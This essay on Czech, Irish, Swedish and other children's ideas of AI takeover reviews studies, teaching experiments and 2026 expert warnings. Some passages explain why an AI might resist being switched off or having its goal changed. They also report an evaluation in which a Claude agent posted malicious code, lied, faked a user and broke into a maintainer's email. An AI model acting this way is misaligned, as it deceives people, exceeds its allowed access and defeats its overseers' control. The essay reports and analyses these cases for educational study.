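In 2025, Lazarová and Zikl held three pilot focus groups with 17 Czech children aged ten and eleven. Some children named videos, series and films about a dangerous or "evil" AI as a possible reason for their fears. The researchers suggest that such fears may be widespread among Czech children, but a pilot study of 17 children is too small to show that. Some of the children had also been embarrassed or even anxious when a chatbot gave them confusing answers, while others had found it funny.

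One of the Swedish pupils had seen films in which robots take over the world, and wondered what would happen if they really did. The pupil said that an AI asked to save the environment by removing the cause of the problems would probably kill us all. Whether or not this example came from a film, it is a rare case of a child explaining how AI might come to harm people. The AI would act without malice, killing people because they cause the problem it was asked to solve.

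Films may also affect what children think a robot is. Jane, in the PopBots lessons, thought that real robots exist only in films, and part of her definition of a robot was that it bosses people about.

These accounts show that some children connect AI with films, but not that films made them afraid. A child who is already uneasy about AI may remember a film because it illustrates her worry, and children who like frightening ideas may choose frightening films. Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking children about AI before and after they watch such a film, and comparing them with children who watch something else. None of the studies of fears described here did this.

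Surveys have measured where children hear about AI in general. In Ireland, 63% ticked platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, about twice as many as ticked school or family. In the Czech survey, 62.9% of pupils said they had come across the term on the internet, 39.5% at school, 32.3% on television or radio and 21.0% from family. Only 1% mentioned YouTube or other video, but pupils wrote their own answers, and many who wrote "the internet" may have meant videos they had watched there.

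A boy of 13 in the Irish consultation said that AI could be a bit scary "when you hear robots take over the world". He had evidently heard this somewhere but did not say where. McLoughlin and McMullen worry that social media could shape children's ideas about AI more than reliable sources do. Their concern is reasonable, but a child who first heard of AI on TikTok may have seen a funny filter there and got the idea of takeover from her brother.

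The Czech researchers asked the same pupils where they had come across the term "AI" and why AI might be dangerous, but did not report whether pupils who had heard of it on television were more likely to mention takeover than those who had heard of it at school. They found that boys and girls named a very similar range of sources, so the type of source alone probably does not explain why boys mentioned takeover twice as often, although boys and girls may well watch different things online.

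### Warnings from people who build AI

Children can now also hear about takeover from the news. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had drawn over 110 million views by 9 September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

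One person can account for several views, and nobody knows how many of the viewers were children. Still, a parent can't dismiss an AI researcher's warning as only a story, the way they could a film.

The Czech and Irish surveys date from 2024, before this news, so they may underestimate how many children would mention takeover now. The posts in Zhu's study end in July 2026, also before Coxon resigned. Repeating the Czech question with its original wording would show whether more than one pupil in ten now gives takeover as a reason, though a rise would not prove that the news caused it.

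Earlier news had reached some children. One of the Swedish pupils interviewed in 2023 mentioned a researcher who no longer wanted to work on AI because he thought it was developing too fast. The pupil agreed that people should slow down and think about the consequences, and then asked, "But, what can we do? Nothing." The pupil had learned from the news that AI might be dangerous, and had a reason to take the danger seriously because somebody who understood the technology had stopped working on it.

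The idea is older than this news. In spring 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, one of the Finnish pupils wrote that AI would destroy the world. Lazarová and Zikl also cite a study published in 2022 in which 146 children aged six to ten came up with metaphors for AI, and danger was already among them.

### What parents pass on

Parents may frighten their children about AI, or be frightened on their behalf. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report, describes Molly Kinder, a mother in Washington, DC. In September, she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye and was walking home from her children's school when she read warnings on social media that AI could cause human extinction. Kinder runs an organisation concerned with how AI affects jobs, so the subject was not new to her, but she said that she "immediately reacted to it as a mother".

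The anecdote is about one unusually well-informed parent. It describes how she came to have the fear but gives no evidence that her children picked it up. Many parents would try hard to keep such a thought from a four-year-old, though children overhear conversations and notice when an adult is upset.

In a 2024 Barnardos survey in Ireland, 59% of the 101 parents who responded said that AI came up in conversation with their children "not much" or never. Although 93% of the parents had some concerns about their children using AI, 53% of the children said they didn't know whether their parents and teachers minded. It therefore seems unlikely that these children had all absorbed their parents' views on whether AI would destroy humanity.

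Among the Irish children, 132 named family as a source of information about AI, almost as many as named school. The older children in the maze study rated smartness much as their own parents did, so a similar link might exist for fear. To find out, researchers would have to ask parents and children the same question about takeover separately, and none of these studies did.

### A question in a school bag

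Children also hear of takeover from adults who ask them about it. In March 2026, a father posted schoolwork he had found in his nine-year-old daughter's backpack. According to An (2026) on a University of Iowa lab's website, the girl had written it for a class assignment on the question "Do you think Robots/AI will control the world one day?"

The girl considered the possibility and proposed a remedy, which began "The only way we can be saved is". Her father hid the rest so that readers could suggest their own solutions. He agreed with her that people could "grow more lazy and not smart" if they left too much to AI. Some of the American fifth-graders had a similar fear.

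One child's assignment doesn't show how often teachers set such questions. In the Irish survey, 60% of the 63 teachers said their pupils never or rarely discussed AI. But a child can get nearly all of the idea from a question like this one. Robots, control and the whole world are already in the wording, so the child decides only whether the takeover will happen. "One day" also makes it hard to answer no, because the day could be a thousand years away.

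The girl may have worried about robots long before her teacher set the topic, or she may have first thought about them that afternoon and found that the story was better with a danger to be saved from. If a researcher had visited her class a week later and asked what was not so good about AI, and she had answered that robots might control the world, the researcher would have counted that as her own idea.

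## How far the children's reasoning is right

A girl who writes that robots might control the world may only be repeating her teacher's question, but the idea could still be true. Researchers and teachers have often judged that children overestimate machines. AI has changed so much since 2017 that some of those judgments need checking against the systems of December 2026. The children's reasons need checking too, since a child can reach a correct answer by a bad argument.

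### How a model learns

ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on *large language models*, programs that contain billions of adjustable numbers. At first the numbers are random and the model produces gibberish. Training begins with a small exercise, which a computer repeats an enormous number of times:

1. A training program gives the model some text and hides the next word.
2. The model assigns a probability to each word that might come next.
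3. The training program compares these probabilities with the real word.
4. It changes the numbers very slightly, so that the model would have given the real word a higher probability.

The Finnish pupils who thought that people install a machine's knowledge were wrong about how it gets there, because nobody types in the answers. But a chatbot does have most of its knowledge before a child first opens it.

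The exercise can produce skills as well as facts. A model could memorise that 37 + 48 makes 85, but there are far too many sums to memorise them all. If the changes lead the model to carry out addition, it will also get sums right that it has never seen. More training on more text gives such general skills more chances to develop. The German pupils who assumed that AI saves its examples and compares each new case with them were describing a different kind of machine. (They would have been right about the PopBots robot, which did exactly that with food.)

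Developers now get a growing share of their improvements from further training after this first stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment. They may give a model maths problems, check its answers automatically, and adjust the numbers so that the model is more likely to repeat what worked. They may also ask people to rate the model's answers and train it to give answers that score well.

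Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. A model can therefore learn to solve problems that its developers can't, as long as they have some way to recognise a solution. This counts against the view of the children who thought that a machine can't surpass the people who made it.

Training improves what a machine can do, and the three-step argument depends only on that, not on whether the improvement counts as learning. Some scholars object to saying that machines learn at all. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it an unfounded assumption that learning and intelligence are things a computer can do. Someone who agrees with her will reject the claim that robots can learn, however well they perform.

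### What a chatbot keeps from a conversation

Many children imagine a robot that gets a little smarter every time somebody talks to it. Chatbots generally don't work this way. When a company releases a model, it normally stops changing the numbers inside it, so a girl who tells a chatbot about her hamster doesn't change the model. The chatbot can use the hamster's name later in the same conversation because the program feeds the earlier messages back into the model. Some chatbots also save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, but these notes don't change the model either.

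One of the sixth-graders at the American open day said that AI gets better over the years. This is true of chatbots, mostly because companies replace the model with a new one. They may use conversations to train the new model, and a child who notices the improvement may easily think her own chats caused it.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that current models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning capabilities. An employee who makes a mistake on Monday can remember the correction and build on it for years, while a model may have only a written note, if someone saved one. So the German researchers who counted "Continuous Learning" as a misconception were right about ordinary chatbots. There was less reason to correct the children in the PopBots classrooms, because their robot did change its answers as soon as they gave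 it a new example.

Machines could still improve quickly without learning from every chat, if AI systems took over building better ones. This is the main short-term worry of Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that AI development is "increasingly automated", which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of the work that goes into it.

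There is evidence against expecting this very soon. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers produced by leading AI agents. The three researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models. They take the possibility of AI improving AI seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. A child who says that robots will get smarter because they learn has a good reason to expect progress, particularly in mathematics and programming, but not to expect equal progress in everything.

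### A famous proof and a pile of laundry

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls the hypothesis the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

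Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

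Nobody had managed this in 167 years, but Claude had help from an expert. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites an account of the months that Alpöge spent guiding Claude. The proof shows what an expert and an AI can do together, and it would be hard to divide the credit between them. Torres also mentions hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which its AI had found from a single prompt. It is much harder to say that a human expert did the clever part of those.

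These results are a better reason to call AI smart than the ones children are likely to give. The children who praised Alexa mostly mentioned its speed and its store of facts, which a search engine also has. Solving a previously unsolved problem is closer to the strategy that the eight- to ten-year-olds in the maze study looked for.

Other tasks give the opposite result. The international assessment found that AI systems could still fail at counting objects and reasoning about physical space, and it called such uneven performance "jagged" (quoted in *AI Safety*, 2026). Robots are also slow at housework. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil predicts that by next year AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. A ten-year-old who folds quickly may still be faster than a robot. Kai Williams suggests that AI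 could solve the hardest maths problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

AI systems also still present guesses as facts. In *Modern LLMs Don’t Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them*, N8 Programs (2026) asked leading models, without internet access, how two prominent critics of AI development think such models should be treated. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly stated, without hedging, that the two see no moral obligation to worry about the welfare of current models. GPT-6 Astra gave a similar answer but expressed doubt about one of the two. Such errors have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, but a child still can't tell from a chatbot's tone whether its answer is correct.

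Training can encourage a model to guess. If a grader gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", the model will score higher by guessing, as pupils do on a multiple-choice test. Seven-year-old Violet's method of asking about sloths, which she knew well, is a good way to catch a model guessing.

There is no agreed way to add up these strengths and weaknesses. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers disagree about what intelligence and generality mean. Whether machines are smarter than people therefore depends on the task, and anyone who wants a single answer has to decide which tasks matter most.

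### Verdicts that have aged and verdicts that have not

In 2019, The Conversation told Liam, the seven-year-old who asked whether robots are smarter than humans, that they were "not as smart as humans yet". One reason was that AlphaGo Zero, the best Go player in the world, could do nothing except play Go. That was a good reason then, but it would not work now, because a single chatbot can help with maths, write a story and fix a computer program. Another was that teamwork was extremely difficult for robots, and an expert answering Liam today would have to check whether it still is.

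Even recent judgments about what AI can do can quickly become outdated. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but had made progress on a related problem. That week Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Alpöge released the proof just over three months later. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

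Children who called Alexa smarter than themselves in 2017 were probably overrating it, since it could not tell one girl what sloths eat. A child who says the same about a chatbot in 2026 is right about most schoolwork, though not about physical tasks such as tidying a room. The researchers who worried about the 2017 answers weren't wrong, but the machines have changed, so anyone who asks children the same question now has to reconsider which answers are too high.

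Some textbooks list forecasts about AI as misconceptions, though the forecasts have not been shown to be wrong. Runestone Academy's *Mythbusting* does this with "AI will outsmart humans". It argues that extra speed and memory only let AI process more data faster, and that AI excels only at narrow tasks. The point about speed is a fair reply to a child who thinks that fast means clever. But developers have also trained models to do things that earlier models could not do at any speed, and the claim about narrow tasks is out of date.

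Experts also disagree about the forecast. In Patel's debate, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that a burst of rapid progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. A teacher can correct a pupil's misunderstanding of how a chatbot works today, but it makes little sense to mark her prediction wrong when specialists are so divided. The teacher can still ask for her reasons.

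The label "misconception" causes a different problem when applied to the statement that "robots can think". Mertala and Fagerlund applied it because they took AI not to be intelligent itself. By that standard, no achievement could make the pupil right, and even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would only be another thing that needs intelligence when people do it. They disagree with the pupil about what thinking is, so better evidence about what machines can do would not resolve the disagreement.

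Two older verdicts have held up well. AI does not know everything, so the gifted German pupils who believed in 2023 that it did were wrong, and they would still be wrong now. No one has shown that AI has feelings, either. A model trained on human writing can produce a sentence about being lonely whether or not it feels anything, so a child cannot conclude from the sentence that the machine is lonely. Runestone Academy makes the stronger claim that AI is not feeling anything, but elsewhere it says that today's systems "most likely lack consciousness", which is easier to defend.

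A child who says that robots will become smarter than people may well be right, and for some tasks she already is. If she believes this because she thinks robots are fast, never make mistakes or know everything, her reasoning is weak. A much better reason is that AI keeps solving kinds of problems it couldn't solve before.

### How a machine could do harm without malice

The answer to Liam also said that "real smartness" is being a good person who helps others. By that definition, a really smart robot can't be dangerous, because being kind is part of being smart. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defines intelligence more narrowly, as skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end. Such skill can serve almost any end, so in principle more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, an idea Bostrom calls the *orthogonality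 thesis*. A brilliant AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or about making as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom argues that a brilliant AI might realise that people matter more than paperclips and still not act on it, because beliefs alone may not motivate anyone. The philosopher David Hume thought that action also requires a desire. Or the AI might be superb at planning but lack whatever ability it takes to understand moral facts. The thesis is about whether such an AI is possible, not how likely it is. Armstrong later defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*.

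Bostrom's second idea explains why even an AI that counts sand could be dangerous. Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, and he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. The AI can't finish counting if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it places no value on its own survival. For the same reason, it is likely to resist anyone who tries to give it a different goal. A smarter AI is more likely to notice these reasons and better at acting on them, which is the connection between "smarter" and "dangerous" that the children's argument usually leaves out.

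In an old thought experiment described on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and wipes out humanity in the process. The idea may come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In November 2026 an AI helped to prove the hypothesis, and no such disaster followed. This is evidence that a machine can become this good at mathematics without pursuing a problem regardless of the harm. It is weaker evidence about an AI that has far more power to act and works without someone like Alpöge to guide it.

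Children rarely explain danger this way, but the Swedish pupil who imagined an AI saving the environment by killing the people who damage it came very close. Children who expect robots to turn mean have a weaker reason, because they assume that a machine will have human emotions. Bostrom warns against this kind of anthropomorphism.

Older children often find it reassuring that a machine has to follow its program. That would be a good reason if people wrote every rule and foresaw the effects. But a trained model's program includes billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and the computer may follow them exactly and still do something its makers never wanted. Psychologists have often asked children whether a machine could have chosen to act differently, but the answer makes little difference to anyone the machine hurts.

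### Whether being smarter is enough to take over

In November 2026, Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by "takeover" Christiano means that anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems would be as helpless as an ordinary citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the risk over those three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

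His reason is based on how developers train models. Field (2026) explains in *'Sock puppets'* that training gives a model an incentive to get high scores, which is not the same as teaching it to help people. A pupil who wants good marks may learn the subject or learn to copy. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, told the same audience that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. He compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult.

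Christiano also described a real incident from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on a public website to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainer got in its way, the agent lied, created a fake user to support its request, and broke into the maintainer's email. The incident shows an AI system treating a person as an obstacle, which until recently people could illustrate only with invented stories, such as those about an AI that makes paperclips. It was not a takeover, and it doesn't show that Claude wanted to hurt anybody.

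In an interview, Paul Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if companies do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Hundreds of recent mathematical results from AI had helped to change his view. These percentages are an expert's judgement, because there are no past cases to calculate them from.

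Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they doubt that capability alone decides what happens. They criticise the view that a superintelligence would override every organisation, law and habit in its way. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but the drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years. The researchers want many kinds of defence against AI's risks, including a society that can withstand failures, and they consider making AI pursue the right aims only one of them.

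Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues against treating AI like a separate species. Liam's question similarly sets robots against humans as if they were two teams. In practice, some people build AI systems, others use them, and others can inspect them, restrict them or refuse to buy them.

Much of the disagreement is about whether these obstacles would stop an AI that was trying to get past them. Clinical trials slow down a drug company because the company obeys the law. Christiano has in mind an AI that can lie and break into email accounts, and such an AI might not wait for permission. But it would still need people or machines to act for it in the physical world, and it would have to plan well in messy situations where nobody can check the answer automatically. Kapoor and colleagues' results suggest that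 AI is much weaker in such situations than in mathematics. Neither side can settle the matter by pointing to the Riemann proof, because a computer can check proofs.

A child reasons soundly if she says that a very clever machine might do what we asked in a way we would hate, and be too clever for us to stop. Several of the people who build these machines share that worry. The simpler argument, that robots will be dangerous because they will be smarter, leaves out what the robots would be trying to do and whether anyone could stop them. It is also too certain, since even Christiano puts the chance of a takeover in those three years at about half.

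## What teachers have found, and what lessons change

Before discussing whether AI will outsmart people, a teacher needs to know what her pupils think AI is, and many of them picture a robot. In *'What Do Children Think About AI?'*, Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher (2026) surveyed 233 pupils aged 9 to 12 at seven primary schools in Cyprus between November 2023 and April 2024. When they showed the pupils eight pictures and asked which depicted AI, 85% chose the robot, 74% chose ChatGPT and 72% chose a robot vacuum cleaner. About half chose TikTok, which uses AI to decide what to show people, and 18% chose a landline phone.

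The pupils found it harder to explain AI in their own words. When asked to define it, 68 wrote that they didn't know what it was. Among the rest, the most common idea was robots, which 50 pupils mentioned. When the researchers asked for a drawing, 77 pupils drew robots. So a pupil who says that AI will take over may be imagining robot soldiers, and could be unworried by a chatbot because it has no body.

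Only 12 pupils described AI as smart. One thought it was very smart but "not smarter than a human because the human programmed it". Another wrote that AI is a robot that "knows many things and it is bad". This is close to the last step of the three-step argument, but the pupil didn't say that AI is bad because it knows many things. A third wrote that AI "controls you in what you do, what to wear", which sounds like a takeover, but the pupil might have been complaining about TikTok. The researchers invited 180 schools and seven agreed to take part, so those seven may not be typical of Cyprus.

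Learners elsewhere are confused in similar ways. Bewersdorff, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Myths, Mis- and Preconceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, searched 591 studies and reviewed the 25 that reported what people in formal education think about AI. They found that learners often know little about how AI works, give it human characteristics, and hold "binary and unspecific views" about its dangers and benefits. The Czech fifth-graders who called AI dangerous but could not name a danger would fit that description. Some of the studies were about university students, so people don't simply grow out of this vagueness.

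### What teachers believe

Pupils may get some of these ideas from their teachers. Antonenko and Abramowitz (2022), in *In-service teachers’ (mis)conceptions of artificial intelligence in K-12 science education*, argue that most American teachers have probably had no formal training in AI and have learned about it mainly from the media. In autumn 2021, they gave 53 science teachers 36 statements about AI, half of which they counted as correct and half as misconceptions. The teachers generally knew that AI is neither new nor a passing fad, but they tended to agree that "AI can learn on its own", which Antonenko and Abramowitz counted as a misconception.

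Whether they were wrong depends on what "on its own" means. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, but people had written the program and set the rule for what counted as winning.

The answer key is harder to defend on danger. It counts "AI is dangerous" as a misconception and "AI presents no danger to humans" as correct. On average, the teachers leaned slightly against both statements. This is sensible, because someone can think AI is mostly safe without believing it could never hurt anyone. But under the key, the teachers were right about the first statement and wrong about the second. To get full marks, a teacher would have to believe that AI poses no danger at all, while experts still disagree about how great the danger is.

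Older teachers were more likely to think AI dangerous, but the study had 36 statements to check, so one such link could easily be due to chance. Antonenko and Abramowitz worry that teachers pass misconceptions on to their pupils. They didn't survey the pupils, so their study can't show whether this happens.

### Children who train their own programs

If pupils overestimate machines because they don't know how machines work, building a smart program might change their minds. Druga and Ko (2021), in *How do children's perceptions of machine intelligence change*, tested this with 52 children aged 7 to 12 at four after-school programmes and community centres in Massachusetts. The children first played with Alexa, the toy robot Cozmo and a talking robot called Jibo. Then, over four weeks, they trained and coded their own programs.

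In one activity, each child gave the computer at least five examples each of funny and serious messages. A character on the screen then looked happy whenever the program classified a new message as funny. In another, children taught a program to recognise rock, paper and scissors through a webcam, and gave it more pictures when it made a mistake. They enjoyed trying to confuse their programs, for example with pictures of dogs wearing sunglasses.

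Before and after the course, the children placed stickers to show whether they thought each device was smarter than they were, would remember them, was friendly, and so on. One site missed its last session because of snow, so the comparison covers only the other three.

Afterwards, more children said the devices were not smarter than them, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. The clearest change was that fewer children thought the devices would remember them. Druga and Ko also report a significant fall in the number who called the devices friendly, but the result (p = 0.017) does not meet the stricter threshold of 0.01 they had set because they were testing five questions.

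Even the answers about memory are ambiguous. Druga and Ko interpret them as growing scepticism about what the devices can do. But one eight-year-old explained that a robot doesn't have to remember things because people have already programmed them in, whereas "humans have to remember the stuff". This child may have said no because they thought only people need to remember things.

Druga and Ko conclude that programming leads many children to stop seeing devices as intelligent and to see them as "fallible but helpful". This conclusion is stronger than the sticker results support, and it relies heavily on what children said during the sessions. Some of those remarks suggest the opposite. A child of seven and a half reasoned that if a computer knows how to learn, people could make a robot that thinks, moves and acts like a person, and that one day someone in your house "could be a robot". This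 child accepted the first step of the three-step argument and used it to predict much more capable machines, though not dangerous ones. Another child of the same age said that a machine was as smart as the person who created it, "but programmed to be smarter".

Druga and Ko did not ask the children whether they were afraid. The questionnaire they shortened for the study originally included items on how safe people feel around a robot, but the children's version left these out. The question about friendliness can't replace them, because a child who decides that Alexa is only programmed to act nice is less impressed by its friendliness but not necessarily frightened.

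Other courses have produced different results. Williams and colleagues taught much younger children in the PopBots classrooms. Opinions there split by age, and the younger children in the group were more likely to call robots smarter than themselves after the lessons. Neither the PopBots study nor Druga and Ko's had a comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the change the teaching caused.

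### A course with a comparison group

In *Does Any AI-Based Activity Contribute to Develop AI Conception?*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2024) studied whether children who had programmed "intelligent" behaviour themselves would see AI as a tool and not as magic. Between November 2022 and May 2023, they worked with 12 fifth- and sixth-grade classes in Turin, Italy. Every class had three programming lessons. Six classes, chosen at random within each school, then had four more lessons, mostly with a small robot called Codey Rocky, which the children programmed to avoid obstacles, follow a black line and obey spoken commands. The other six continued with their normal schoolwork as a comparison group.

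Before and after the extra lessons, the children answered 26 questions about Codey Rocky's mind, such as whether it can understand. They could answer "not at all" (0 points), "a little" (1) or "a lot" (2), for a maximum score of 52. Among the 192 children in the analysis, the average fell from 20.8 to 19.8 in the robot classes and from 22.0 to 20.4 in the others. None of these differences was statistically significant, and because scores fell in both groups, there is little reason to credit the lessons with the small drop in the robot classes.

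Belief in the robot's mind stayed about the same. Baldoni and colleagues suggest that the children may have learned to use the programming tools without understanding how the robot's behaviour worked. There may also have been less to correct than the researchers feared, since an average of about 20 points over 26 questions puts a typical answer already below "a little". The first test also came after the three programming lessons, so it would have missed any change those lessons caused.

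The robot in these lessons didn't learn anything. It followed rules the children gave it, such as to turn when its sensor detected an obstacle. A lesson like this can show children that people program robots, but not how a machine might come to do something that nobody programmed, which is what makes the idea of machines outgrowing their makers plausible.

The researchers asked the children whether people become more intelligent by learning new things, and the children's views hardly changed in either group. They did not ask whether Codey Rocky becomes more intelligent that way, how smart the robot was, or whether the children were afraid of it.

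### Robots on stage

Children can also learn about robots by putting on a play with them. *A child-robot theater afterschool program can promote children’s conceptualization* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a nine-week programme for children aged 6 to 10 at a school in Virginia in autumn 2022. The children drew, danced and made music with several kinds of robot, then performed a Halloween play with them. The humanoid robot Nao gave half of each weekly lecture, including some of the teaching about what robots can and cannot do.

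Of the 38 children who attended, 21 took part in the research. The researchers interviewed 16 of them before the programme and 11 afterwards, asking whether a robot, a baby and a beetle could do or feel each of 20 things. An answer of "no" scored 0, "kinda" scored 0.5 and "yes" scored 1. These were the average scores for robots:

| What robots can do or feel | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Think (cognitive abilities) | 0.88 | 0.93 |
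| Choose (agency) | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Have emotions | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Have bodily sensations, such as hunger | 0.47 | 0.44 |

Children rated robots' ability to think about as highly as before, but rated their agency lower. If this pattern is real, it matters for the argument about danger, which assumes that a robot can choose.

The evidence for this pattern is weak, however. Dong and colleagues single out the drop in agency as significant, but when they compared it with the changes for babies and beetles, they found no reliable difference. The study also had no comparison group of children who missed the programme. Only 11 of the 21 children gave answers at the end, and the researchers replaced the missing answers with averages, so nearly half of the "after" scores did not come from interviews.

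The score for emotions rose slightly, perhaps because every week of the programme the children heard a story in which a robot called Milo goes trick-or-treating and feels fear, anger and joy.

In open-ended interviews with nine children, the researchers also saw attitudes change. Beforehand, children said that robots should "do whatever I say". Afterwards, they spoke more often of caring for robots, and one said that robots should do what they want to or can do. Oddly, the children became more respectful of what robots want while rating them lower on the ability to choose. They may just have grown fond of the robots, or learned from the adults to handle expensive machines gently.

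The "feel scared" question is about whether a robot can feel scared. The study did not measure whether the children were scared of robots.

### When researchers do measure fear

A course for older pupils came closer to testing whether people who think a machine is more intelligent also think it is less safe. *Alexa, Can I Program You?* (Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng, 2021) describes five-day online workshops that taught 47 American pupils aged 11 to 18 to program Alexa. On a scale from 1 to 7, the pupils' average rating of Alexa's intelligence rose from 5.6 to 6.0. Their average safety rating, initially 5.4, did not change significantly. Their agreement that Alexa was smarter than they were, already very high at 6.1, did not change significantly either.

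These pupils came to think Alexa was more intelligent, but they did not come to think it was less safe. Those who thought it more intelligent also tended to trust it more, the opposite of what the three-step argument implies. But they were judging a voice assistant that sets timers and tells jokes, and a pupil can trust Alexa while worrying about far more powerful machines.

In *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits*, Theophilou, Koyutürk and colleagues (2023) describe a lesson they designed partly to reduce fear. In a two-hour workshop, 21 pupils aged 16 to 18 in Palermo tried to make ChatGPT teach them about democracy in a natural way, without long lists. The task was difficult and was meant to show them the program's limits. They then learned how to give it better instructions and tried again.

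The pupils rated five statements about practical threats from AI before and after the workshop, and their average agreement fell from 4.17 to 3.73 out of 7. Agreement that AI causes people to lose work fell most clearly, from 4.6 to 3.3. Agreement that AI is a long-term threat to human safety, the statement closest to takeover, did not fall significantly. There was again no comparison group, and the pupils, who had just had a two-hour lesson on AI's limits, could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find.

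The method also relied on ChatGPT doing badly. A pupil who tries the same exercise with a chatbot from 2026 may be impressed. If she had felt calmer because she thought AI can't follow complicated instructions, she would no longer have that reason.

Pupils can also learn a lot about AI without changing their opinion of what it will do. For *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026), Bergh, Vassar and colleagues surveyed 205 pupils aged 12 to 17 before a one-day workshop and 163 after it. The pupils reported a much better understanding of how developers train AI systems, and 64% of those who commented said that learning how AI works was the most useful part. But their views on whether AI's effect on society will be positive did not change significantly. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could compare the two groups but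 not each pupil's answers before and after.

Younger children's fears may be easier to change, at least briefly. After the museum children tried AI with Kosoy and colleagues, they found it less scary and were less likely to think it can get upset (33%, down from 60%). There were too few children to tell whether they were less scared because they no longer thought AI had moods.

Researchers who measure anxiety about AI often don't ask about takeover. In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), pupils worried most that AI would make people lazier (4.46 out of 7). They were less anxious about learning to use AI (3.09). The questions covered learning about AI and being replaced by it, so takeover could not have been rated highest. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) found that pupils who built chatbots became more aware that chatbots make things up. Its questionnaire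 covered knowledge, confidence and anthropomorphism, but not fear.

### Correcting the idea, or discussing it

Teachers can't wait for better studies, because pupils are already asking questions. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *AI isn't just robots* recommends one approach for young children, which is to correct the picture of AI behind their questions. Its author, a teacher, recalls a ten-year-old who confused the Great Plague with zombies on television and sincerely asked whether it was "when the zombie apocalypse happened". Children can just as easily mix up news about AI with films about robots.

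The advice is mostly about language. Adults should avoid calling a device "he" or "she" or saying that a computer "hates" them. If a child says that Alexa told her a joke and "she's funny", the adult might answer that he loves using computers to find new jokes. Adults should describe AI as a tool, point out when it makes silly suggestions, and ask children what a computer can't do. The reasoning is that a child who thinks of a device as a person will make assumptions about what it knows, whether it is good and how far to trust it.

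Other supporters of this approach want children to feel in control. *Why We Should Teach Kids to Call the Robot 'It'* (Shellenbarger, 2019) quotes the psychologist Jennifer Jipson, who advises parents to help children see "that we're the ones who created that ability". The roboticist Cynthia Breazeal says that children in the PopBots lessons admitted the robot could beat them at rock-paper-scissors, but reasoned that they had programmed it, "so I'm actually smarter". That idea probably pleases young children, but people can write a chess program that beats them every time.

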